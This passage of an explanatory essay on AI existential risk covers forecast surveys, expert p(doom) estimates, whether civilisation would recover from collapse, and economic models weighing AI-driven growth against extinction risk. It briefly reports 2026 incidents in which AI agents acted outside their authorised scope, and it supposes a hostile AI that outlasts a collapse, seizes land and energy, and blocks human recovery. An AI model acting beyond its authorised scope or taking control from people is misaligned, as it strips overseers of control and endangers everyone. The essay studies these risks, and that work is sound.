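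Growiec and Prettner cite Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and scores their accuracy. As of March 2026, its average forecast was about a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) were much higher, at one in six for all causes over the coming century and one in ten for AI. Growiec and Prettner describe Ord's total as a probability of extinction, but he was estimating existential catastrophe, a broader category, so his estimate for extinction alone would be lower.

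Metaculus users also have a reason to understate the danger. Suppose a site penalises a forecast p by p² if humanity survives and by (1 − p)² if it dies out. Someone who believes the risk is 5% would normally minimise the expected penalty, 0.95p² + 0.05(1 − p)², by answering 5%. But after extinction nobody would be left to receive the second penalty, so a forecaster who cares only about the score can ignore it and minimise the first by answering zero. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that this probably makes Metaculus forecasts too optimistic, though nobody knows by how much.

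Organisers can avoid this problem by scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, but the results are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after criticism. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

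### Polls with other definitions

Some alarming results concern much smaller disasters. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). IDM reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. COVID-19 passed the thresholds for deaths and losses without coming close to ending civilisation.

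Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. That is a much weaker claim than a 64% chance of catastrophe, because a major risk can still be unlikely to lead to disaster.

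The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used a definition closer to existential catastrophe. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

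Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on what they are asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried about AI catastrophe than most.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers were close to those humans gave, but this gives the human estimates little independent support, since the models learned from human writing that probably included some of the same estimates.

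### Individual estimates

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The definition of "doom" varies between estimates.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears there with 46%, which he published in 2023 as the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of most people dying in the same period at 20%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes his September 2026 warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

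The table compares six other statements. Geoffrey Hinton's comes from International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and Evan Hubinger's from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving's and Marcus Williams's come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which takes Williams's from a press report. Yoshua Bengio's and Dario Amodei's come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

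| Person | Probability | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction from AI | A decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
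| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | Not stated |

If the annual risk is constant, Hinton's 10% chance within a decade means about 1.05% a year, or about 54% in total by 2100. A 10% chance spread over the whole period to 2100 means about 0.14% a year. Hinton may not expect the risk to stay constant, since most of it could come from a single transition, but quoting his 10% without the decade makes the risk sound much lower. He called the figure "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

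### Why experts disagree

Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. Growiec and Prettner say that p(doom) depends partly on exposure to the main arguments about AI safety, and they cite Field's survey, which found the "tool" and "agent" camps, as evidence. Those arguments may change minds, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read them.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) compared people's reasoning instead of their numerical estimates. They analysed 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately broke guests' arguments about AI into premises, and a third combined the results. Each premise was a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

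This produced 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers and found incompatible conclusions in 7,526 of them. The models then searched for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on any other disagreement. The expected shares in the table are those that would result if people disagreed about each kind of premise in proportion to how often they use it.

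| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the present state of AI, and both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, leaving time for countermeasures, and thinks good AI systems could protect people from bad ones much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects AI to modify itself in ways that make any lasting guarantee of safety impossible, and points out that humanity could not try again after an existential catastrophe.

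Other guests divided along similar lines. Pessimists mainly argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Optimists often argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve. Progress over the next few years could test the claim about timing, but a superintelligence that arrived later could still be dangerous.

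Guests on one podcast don't represent AI researchers in general. The models also had to fill in at least one unstated premise for 76% of all conclusions about AI. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they didn't check how opposing arguments were compared. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. It too traced the dispute mainly to differing forecasts and causal beliefs, and the experts barely converged. Evidence can settle some of those questions in time to be useful, but people may not learn whether a loss of control is reversible until it has happened.

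### Track records and recent evidence

Forecasters can build a track record on questions that are answered soon. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention. This is useful evidence of how well forecasters judge near-term progress. But someone can predict next year's test scores accurately without knowing whether people could regain control of a superintelligence, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

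The 2026 incidents, in which AI agents acted outside their authorised scope, show that developers' controls can fail with existing systems, but they do not show how often such failures would become irreversible or lead to extinction.

Small differences between the estimates deserve little weight, since a change in question wording or sample can produce them. The large differences reflect real disagreement about how AI will develop and whether people could recover from mistakes, and averaging the answers doesn't resolve it. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk would be worth accepting, and decline to choose a probability of their own.

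## Whether civilisation would recover, and what a collapse would forfeit

Surveys of AI risk estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but how much would be lost depends partly on what any survivors could do afterwards. A disaster that leaves survivors may be more likely than extinction. Brian Tomasik, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), reproduces a 2008 survey whose median estimates were a 10% chance of nuclear war killing more than a billion people and a 1% chance of it causing extinction. For an engineered pandemic, the figures were 10% and 2%.

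### Would enough people survive?

Few people have studied whether civilisation would recover from a collapse. 80,000 Hours suggests in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. In an essay on collapse and extinction, she considers three imagined catastrophes and judges how likely each would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She also guesses the death toll at which extinction becomes more likely than not.

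| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, a more severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

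Rodriguez's confidence comes largely from her estimate that 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the planet. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. If half of humanity died, she expects that more than 50 million people would still have the skills and resources to feed themselves. Other survivors could live on leftover food, fuel and medicine while they learned to farm or fish. She calls this the grace period and thinks it would last one to ten years. If billions of people survived, they would use up the stocks within about a year, and she expects many of them would die fighting over what remained.

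Damage would also vary from place to place. Models of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia suggest cooling of 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but 5–10°C in the Southern, so farming might continue in countries such as Australia and New Zealand.

Rodriguez uses a calculation to show how hard it would be to kill everyone. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This result depends heavily on independence. If there were also a 5% chance that a single event would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

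The deaths of stranded explorers are a reason to doubt that civilisation would recover. More than 100 men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did, and other expeditions starved in much milder places. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contains most of the knowledge that would have saved such explorers. Modern survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic bottles. But they would have to master survival skills while hungry, and reading about them may not be enough.

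The survivors' behaviour is harder to predict. People usually cooperate after natural disasters, but they can normally expect outside help. Rodriguez thinks violence would subside once there was enough food to go round. She reports spending only one or two hours on her section about conflict, so this conclusion is weaker than her point about how few people would be needed. *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk* (Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing disaster psychology assumes stable institutions, and that a society can't remain stable if its members can no longer cope mentally.

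### Rebuilding farms and factories

If the survivors' descendants lost both industry and farming, they would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Rodriguez examined their chances in a separate draft, which she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that the main requirement was a stable climate, and that survivors in a suitable climate could farm again within years. Florian Jehn is less sure in *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024). Modern humans had existed for nearly 200,000 years before they began farming, which suggests that the step is unlikely unless the climate explains the delay.

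Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and then spread. We can infer little from this about how easy it was, because trade had already connected the world so closely that other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialise independently. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages, colonial wealth and a culture that rewarded invention.

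Rodriguez's central guess is that an agricultural society would take about 10,000 years to industrialise, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. Her pessimistic estimate, which assumes Britain was lucky, is about 90,000 years. She then considers how much faster or slower a second attempt would be because of what the first civilisation left behind.

| What differs the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
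| Fewer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying the factors makes recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. That shortens her central guess to between 100 and 3,700 years and her pessimistic one to between 1,000 and 33,000 years. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, which she describes as very speculative. Without that factor, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast, so a second industrial revolution could take longer than the first.

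Jehn uses the pace of past development instead. He allows about 2,000 years to get from foraging to established farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and 500 to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These figures describe successful transitions under good conditions, so they estimate how long a recovery would probably take if it happened, not how likely it is. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely if the environment is still in reasonable condition, but he is uncertain whether society would industrialise again.

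Past disasters give some reason for optimism about recovery. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europe's people, yet European states, farming and written learning survived. Some historians credit it with helping to start the industrial revolution, because survivors had more wealth and could demand higher wages, though Rodriguez notes that the economist Gregory Clark found these gains had disappeared within a century. The Black Death shows that a society can keep its institutions after losing perhaps half its people, but rebuilding institutions after losing them is harder.

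Jehn also describes a study by Riris and colleagues, who used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in population over the past 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines recovered faster, but Jehn points out that modern civilisation has little practice at recovering.

### What could prevent a recovery

Survivors could melt down the metal in old buildings and cars, but they couldn't reuse coal that had already been burned. Rodriguez thinks enough coal remains within reach. In 2018 the world's largest coal mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, produced about 100 million tons, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could work it without very advanced equipment. Survivors elsewhere could use charcoal, which burns hotter than coal but requires large areas of forest.

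Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* supplied much of Rodriguez's technical detail, is more cautious. He has written that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at the least. Readers of Jehn's article disagreed about this. One argued that industry depends on a growing supply of fossil fuel, so a civilisation that had run short might never recover. Another said that some coal is still easy to reach, and recommended Haydn Belfield's chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse*.

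In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that civilisation would recover from a collapse at 95% or more with today's natural resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. On his figures, using up these fuels could at least double the chance that a collapse is permanent, from 5% or less to more than 10%.

Skills can disappear too. Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Islanders in the Vanuatu archipelago forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and were trapped for generations. A small population can lose skills because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and few are talented enough to make up the loss. Researchers call this the Tasmanian effect.

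Books make it less likely that survivors would lose essential knowledge. Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare, and books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Books preserve germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry better than they preserve practical skills such as surgery or precision manufacturing. Survivors would also need enough spare food to support people while they studied and experimented.

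Rodriguez doubts that disgust at technology would stop recovery, because every group of survivors would have to reject technology and keep rejecting it. She is more worried about climate change, because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. This is the main reason she came to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than her draft suggested.

Her draft puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%, but this estimate includes only the risk that a natural disaster would wipe people out first. It uses the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year that Snyder-Beattie's group put on natural extinction risk. With a looser limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, her pessimistic recovery times give a chance of only 32% to 93%. Neither calculation includes permanent damage to farmland or further catastrophes caused by people.

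### The cyclical and decay models

A rebuilt civilisation could invent nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and misaligned AI again, and collapse again. Recovery would therefore not restore everything the first collapse had put at risk. To measure the loss, we need to estimate the chance that humanity eventually reaches lasting security, including cases where it collapses several times first.

The cyclical and decay models estimate this chance using a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state.

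| State | What it means |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left, and the process ends |
| Survival | People struggle to stay alive in the years or decades after an extreme catastrophe |
| Preindustrial | Society is stable but lacks industrial technology |
| Industrial | Industry exists, but not yet the means to destroy civilisation |
| Perils | People can cause a collapse or extinction and have no backup settlements |
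| Multiplanetary | At least two self-sustaining settlements exist |
| Interstellar | Settlements exist around more than one star, which the models treat as lasting security |

A successful civilisation moves down the table towards the interstellar state. In the perils state it may advance, die out, or fall back to an earlier stage. The table has no separate state for permanent stagnation, so if people stay preindustrial until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, they eventually enter the extinction state.

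In the cyclical model, civilisation has the same odds of getting through the perils state on every attempt. The decay model lets those odds change with the number of previous collapses. They might drop suddenly when easily accessible coal runs out, or gradually as each civilisation uses up phosphorus and scatters metals too thinly to recover. They might also improve for the first few attempts if rebuilt societies are more careful.

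How quickly the odds of success decline with each attempt affects what is worth protecting. If humanity could rebuild only two or three times, saving resources for later attempts might help more than speeding up the first recovery. A nuclear war that destroyed buildings and materials would also do more long-term harm than a pandemic that killed as many people but left everything else intact. If the odds hardly declined but each attempt was unlikely to succeed, small permanent harms such as toxic pollution would matter more, because they would reduce the chance of success in many attempts.

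A more detailed version measures progress through the dangerous period in years. Suppose, again for illustration, that the risk of collapse is 0.2% a year and a depression sets technology back by ten years. The extra decade adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. If a collapse would reduce the chance of lasting security by a fifth, the depression reduces humanity's long-run prospects by about 0.4%.

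All these models leave out a good deal, including whether later societies would be kinder or crueller and how long each recovery takes. A gap of 10,000 years might leave the next civilisation better off than a gap of 500, because forests would have regrown and more of the carbon dioxide would have left the air.

### How much of the future a collapse forfeits

A simplified example with invented odds shows how the two models differ. Each passage through the dangerous period counts as one era, which ends in lasting security (probability 0.6), extinction (0.1) or collapse (0.3). After a collapse, people recover with probability 0.9 and begin a new era. Otherwise, they never reach security.

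In the cyclical model every era has these odds. Let V be the chance of eventually reaching security, measured at the start of an era. Humanity either succeeds in this era, or collapses, recovers and is back where it started, so

V = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × V, and hence V = 0.6/(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.82.

Just after a collapse, humanity has a 0.9 chance of recovering and, if it recovers, a 0.82 chance of eventual security. Its overall chance of security is therefore about 0.74, a tenth lower than before the collapse. In this model, the share of humanity's prospects forfeited always equals the chance of not recovering. If recovery were certain, a collapse would forfeit only the lives lost and the time spent rebuilding.

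Suppose, as in the decay model, that every era after the first has worse odds: 0.4 for security, 0.3 for extinction and 0.3 for collapse. The chance of eventual security at the start of a later era is 0.4/0.73, or about 0.55. Just after the first collapse it is 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.49. At the start of the first era it is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.75.

| | At the start | Just after the first collapse | Share forfeited |
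|---|---|---|---|
| Same odds in every era | 0.82 | 0.74 | A tenth |
| Worse odds in later eras | 0.75 | 0.49 | A third |

Extinction would forfeit everything, so in the second case a collapse is a third as bad as extinction by this measure, even though people have a 90% chance of rebuilding. If recovery were certain, a collapse would still forfeit about 26% of humanity's prospects because of the worse later odds. So someone can think civilisation would almost certainly recover and still consider a collapse a serious threat to the long-run future.

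### How an AI-caused collapse would differ

AI might trigger the collapse but play no part in what follows. It could help someone create a pandemic, or a cyberattack by AI could start a war. The AI systems would then shut down as the power failed, and the evidence about recovery from other disasters would apply fairly directly. Humanity might still get AI's benefits, but centuries or millennia later. Even at a discount rate of 0.2% a year, a benefit delayed by 1,000 years counts for only about 14% as much.

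A hostile AI that survived the collapse could prevent recovery altogether. It might take the land and energy people needed, or stop any group that began to rebuild. Rodriguez's reassuring calculation would no longer hold, because the groups' fates would not be independent. An AI with worldwide reach, unlike a local drought, could threaten all of them at once. If the chance of recovery were zero, humanity would forfeit all its prospects, even if millions of people were still alive.

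A hostile AI could block recovery only if it could keep itself running after the collapse. If it still relied on people to maintain its power stations and make its replacement parts, it might fail soon after they stopped. Whether it would block recovery therefore depends partly on how much of the economy it had automated beforehand.

Extensive automation would also make a collapse more dangerous if the AI stopped working. In *Systemic Existential Risk*, David Manheim discusses the possibility that a certain kind of complexity makes society fragile enough to create a catastrophic or even existential risk. A world that relied on AI for food, power and medicine could be fragile in this way.

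Rodriguez's estimates are based on a world that still has more than a billion subsistence farmers, as well as engineers and doctors who can teach others. After several generations of full automation, there might be almost no such people left. People can relearn a technology from ruins only if they can work out how it was made, and an AI might have designed its machines without writing manuals that people could follow. Leftover food would still give survivors a grace period, but they would have more to learn during it and fewer teachers.

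Survivors could use books from before the age of AI to return to older methods. They could grow potatoes or build a waterwheel without understanding an automated factory. The danger would be greatest in the first few years, when billions of people would need food that they no longer knew how to produce without the failed system. If enough of them survived, they could probably rebuild a simpler society long before they could restore what AI had built. Recovery would be easier if some farms and power stations could still run without AI.

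This rough comparison uses the odds from the cyclical example for later eras and changes only the chance of recovering from the present collapse. If AI only triggered the collapse and the recovery chance were 0.9, the chance of eventual security would be 0.74. If dependence on AI reduced the recovery chance to 0.5, the chance of eventual security would be 0.41. If a hostile AI blocked every attempt to recover, the chance of eventual security would be zero. No one has measured the recovery chance in any of these cases.

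### Building AI in a damaged world

Survivors might recover and then develop AI under worse conditions. Tomasik argues that catastrophes make war more likely, and that war makes countries develop technology quickly, take greater risks and distrust one another. The United States built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, and later conflicts helped persuade India, Pakistan and Israel to start their own nuclear weapons programmes. Countries racing to build AI might similarly neglect safety and refuse to share control.

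He also considers the present world unusually peaceful and humane by historical standards. A catastrophe would leave the character of the next society to chance, and he thinks it could more easily turn out worse than ours than better. A ruthless dictatorship might rebuild industry as successfully as a democracy, since military competition rewards technology whether or not a government respects its people.

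The argument about war is most convincing for a disaster that leaves several countries weakened but still industrial. Their governments could remember who had attacked them and start building AI again within years. If survivors went back to foraging, today's rivalries would mean little by the time anyone could make a computer. New rivalries might replace them, but there is less reason to expect those to be worse than today's.

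Tomasik wrote from the standpoint of people who want above all to reduce suffering, and he worried that a reckless race would create AI that caused a great deal of it. In a note added in 2015, he was less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering, because some disasters, especially those caused by malicious biotechnology, might end humanity and so prevent it from spreading suffering into space. For someone who wants humanity to have a long future, the same risk of extinction is a reason to prevent catastrophes. The argument about war and hasty AI development doesn't depend on either view.

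A damaged world might instead be more careful. Slower economic growth could give people more time to think about AI before building it, although Tomasik notes that growth also pays for research and can make societies less hostile. A shared danger can bring rivals together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began to cooperate when they faced problems neither group could solve alone. Survivors of an AI disaster would also have direct evidence of what could go wrong, but it would help only if they knew what had caused the disaster and their descendants believed them.

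Greater caution in later eras would reduce the loss in the worked example. If each later era had a 0.7 chance of security, 0.05 of extinction and 0.25 of collapse, the first collapse would reduce humanity's prospects by only about 4%. A collapse would improve those prospects only if later eras had more than a 95% chance of eventually reaching security, compared with 82% in the original cyclical example. The survivors' descendants would have to be far more careful than we are to offset the one-in-ten chance that civilisation never recovers, and their caution would not help the people who died in the collapse.

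## Weighing AI's economic benefits against a risk of extinction

Deciding whether to develop AI requires weighing the likelihood and harm of a catastrophe against the extra income and longer lives that people would give up without it. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) compares the gains that successful AI could bring with the danger, and asks when society should continue and when it should stop. His answer depends less on how rich AI could make people than on how much the extra money would benefit them.

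### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a planner acting for everyone chooses how many years, T, to run an AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. The planner then switches it off, and if humanity has survived, consumption stays at its final level forever. If consumption starts at 1, it ends at exp(gT), and the chance of survival is exp(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

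To compare the two, the planner needs a measure of utility, which is how much a year of life is worth at each level of consumption. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He uses a typical US estimate that a life is worth $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. He calls this ratio v and sets it at 6 today.

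Extra consumption adds less to utility the richer people are. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly the benefit shrinks. When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount and there is no upper limit. Utility has a ceiling if γ is above 1. With γ at 2, for example, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. The average American's utility is now 6, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7.

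With log utility, survivors have a utility of v + gT, so the planner maximises

exp(−δT)(v + gT).

Running the AI a little longer adds utility at the rate g, but it also puts everything gained so far at risk, which costs δ(v + gT). The planner stops when the two are equal, which gives

T = 1/δ − v/g.

With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and v at 6, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. These figures match the working paper's. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the result, because they multiply the gains and losses equally.

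The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction even though running the AI raises expected utility only slightly, from 6 with the AI off to about 6.7. Stopping after 20 years would raise it to about 6.55, nearly four-fifths of that gain, with an 18% risk of extinction. A small change in the planner's values could therefore make a much shorter run preferable.

The answer is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2%, the formula gives a negative T, so the planner never turns the AI on. T becomes negative when the risk exceeds about 1.7%. Jones calls both the 1% and 2% values "completely made up".

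If the yearly risk is 1%, the planner runs the AI only if growth exceeds 6%. The 10% in the example is five times the average US rate over the past 150 years. In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) argues that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however well AI does everything else, which is a reason to doubt that growth would reach 10%. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and US growth stayed at about 2%. He still thinks AI could raise growth substantially over the next 25 years. But if AI raised growth only to 5%, even a planner with log utility would leave it off at a 1% yearly risk.

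### What happens when utility has a ceiling

For any γ, the stopping rule is to run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, which is 10 times in the example. When γ is 2, this ratio is 7c − 1. It starts at 6 and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption reaches that level in about four and a half years. The extinction risk over that time is 4.4%, which the working paper rounds to 4%.

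| Risk aversion, γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The planner eventually stops in all three cases, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. In an earlier paper, *Life and Growth*, Jones found that safety eventually outweighs growth for many standard utility functions, including logarithmic utility.

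The 40-year run also depends on his assumption that growth stops when the AI does. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets the economy keep growing at 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best run falls from 37 years to 15. The difference is much smaller when γ is higher, because the planner would stop the AI early anyway.

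Houlden also considers a six-month pause that makes AI safer, assuming AI brings 30% growth and a yearly risk of 1%. The pause reduces that risk by 5% or 10% of its value. It is worth the lost growth only if extra consumption keeps adding a good deal to utility and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. Houlden's separate calculation of the ideal pause length originally contained an error. The corrected code, announced in August 2025, supports pauses in cases where the original did not.

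### A one-off gamble

In his second model, Jones replaces the choice of T with a single decision about whether to adopt AI. Adopting it carries an immediate risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, faster growth continues forever. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner would accept. The first column uses a γ of 1.01, which is very close to log utility.

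| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, summarises the first row as about 33% for log utility and "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3. The "2% or less" fits the working paper's result for γ = 3, but the working paper gives 4.9% for γ = 2. The slides don't list their inputs, and Houlden describes a version of the model that treats discounting differently, which may explain the difference.

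The case of γ = 2 shows why infinite wealth makes so little difference. The planner adds up utility over time, giving each year 2% less weight than the year before. One percentage point accounts for deaths, and the other is the discount rate minus the birth rate. Utility at its ceiling of 7 every year adds up to 7/0.02 = 350. People fall short of the ceiling by 1/c, where c is consumption, so growth shrinks the shortfall. At 2% growth, the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. At 10% growth, it is about 8, which leaves about 342. Infinite consumption removes the shortfall and gives the full 350.

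The planner therefore compares 325 for certain with a gamble on either 342 or 350, depending on the case. The gamble breaks even at an extinction risk of 4.9% when the payoff is 342 and 7.1% when it is 350. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling, so AI mainly gets them there sooner.

Log utility has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists generally focus on values of γ above 1.

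Longer lives have a much larger effect. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the combined yearly rate from 2% to 1.5%, so the same utility each year is worth a third more in total. That alone would justify an extinction risk of up to a quarter, since a three-quarters chance of four-thirds the utility has the same expected value as the original utility. This is why the acceptable risk is still above 25% when γ is 3. An extra television adds little to the life of someone who is already rich, but an extra year of good life is as valuable as any other. As Jones puts it, longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Bostrom's argument for accepting a high risk also relies on AI extending people's lives.

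Lower discounting can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at −0.45%, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

The 91% result relies on a questionable assumption about population. Jones holds the birth rate constant as a share of the population, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. He says his general point about longer lives doesn't depend on this, and gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year. In that example, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50% without discounting, but the 91% result no longer holds.

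Houlden describes a version in which people discount their own future at one rate and the planner discounts future generations at another. If people discount their own lives by 1% a year, halving a 1% death rate still makes each life worth a third more. The planner's discount rate multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, and the acceptable risk stays at about 25%. This fits Jones's statement that the result holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

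### Growth at machine speed

Growiec and Prettner compare a world in which people stay in charge with one in which AI takes over. In the first, the economy grows 1.75% a year. In the second, machines do all the work, so output can grow as fast as the supply of computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner expect 20–30% growth a year, based on the historical pace of improvement in computing, and try values from 5% to 40%.

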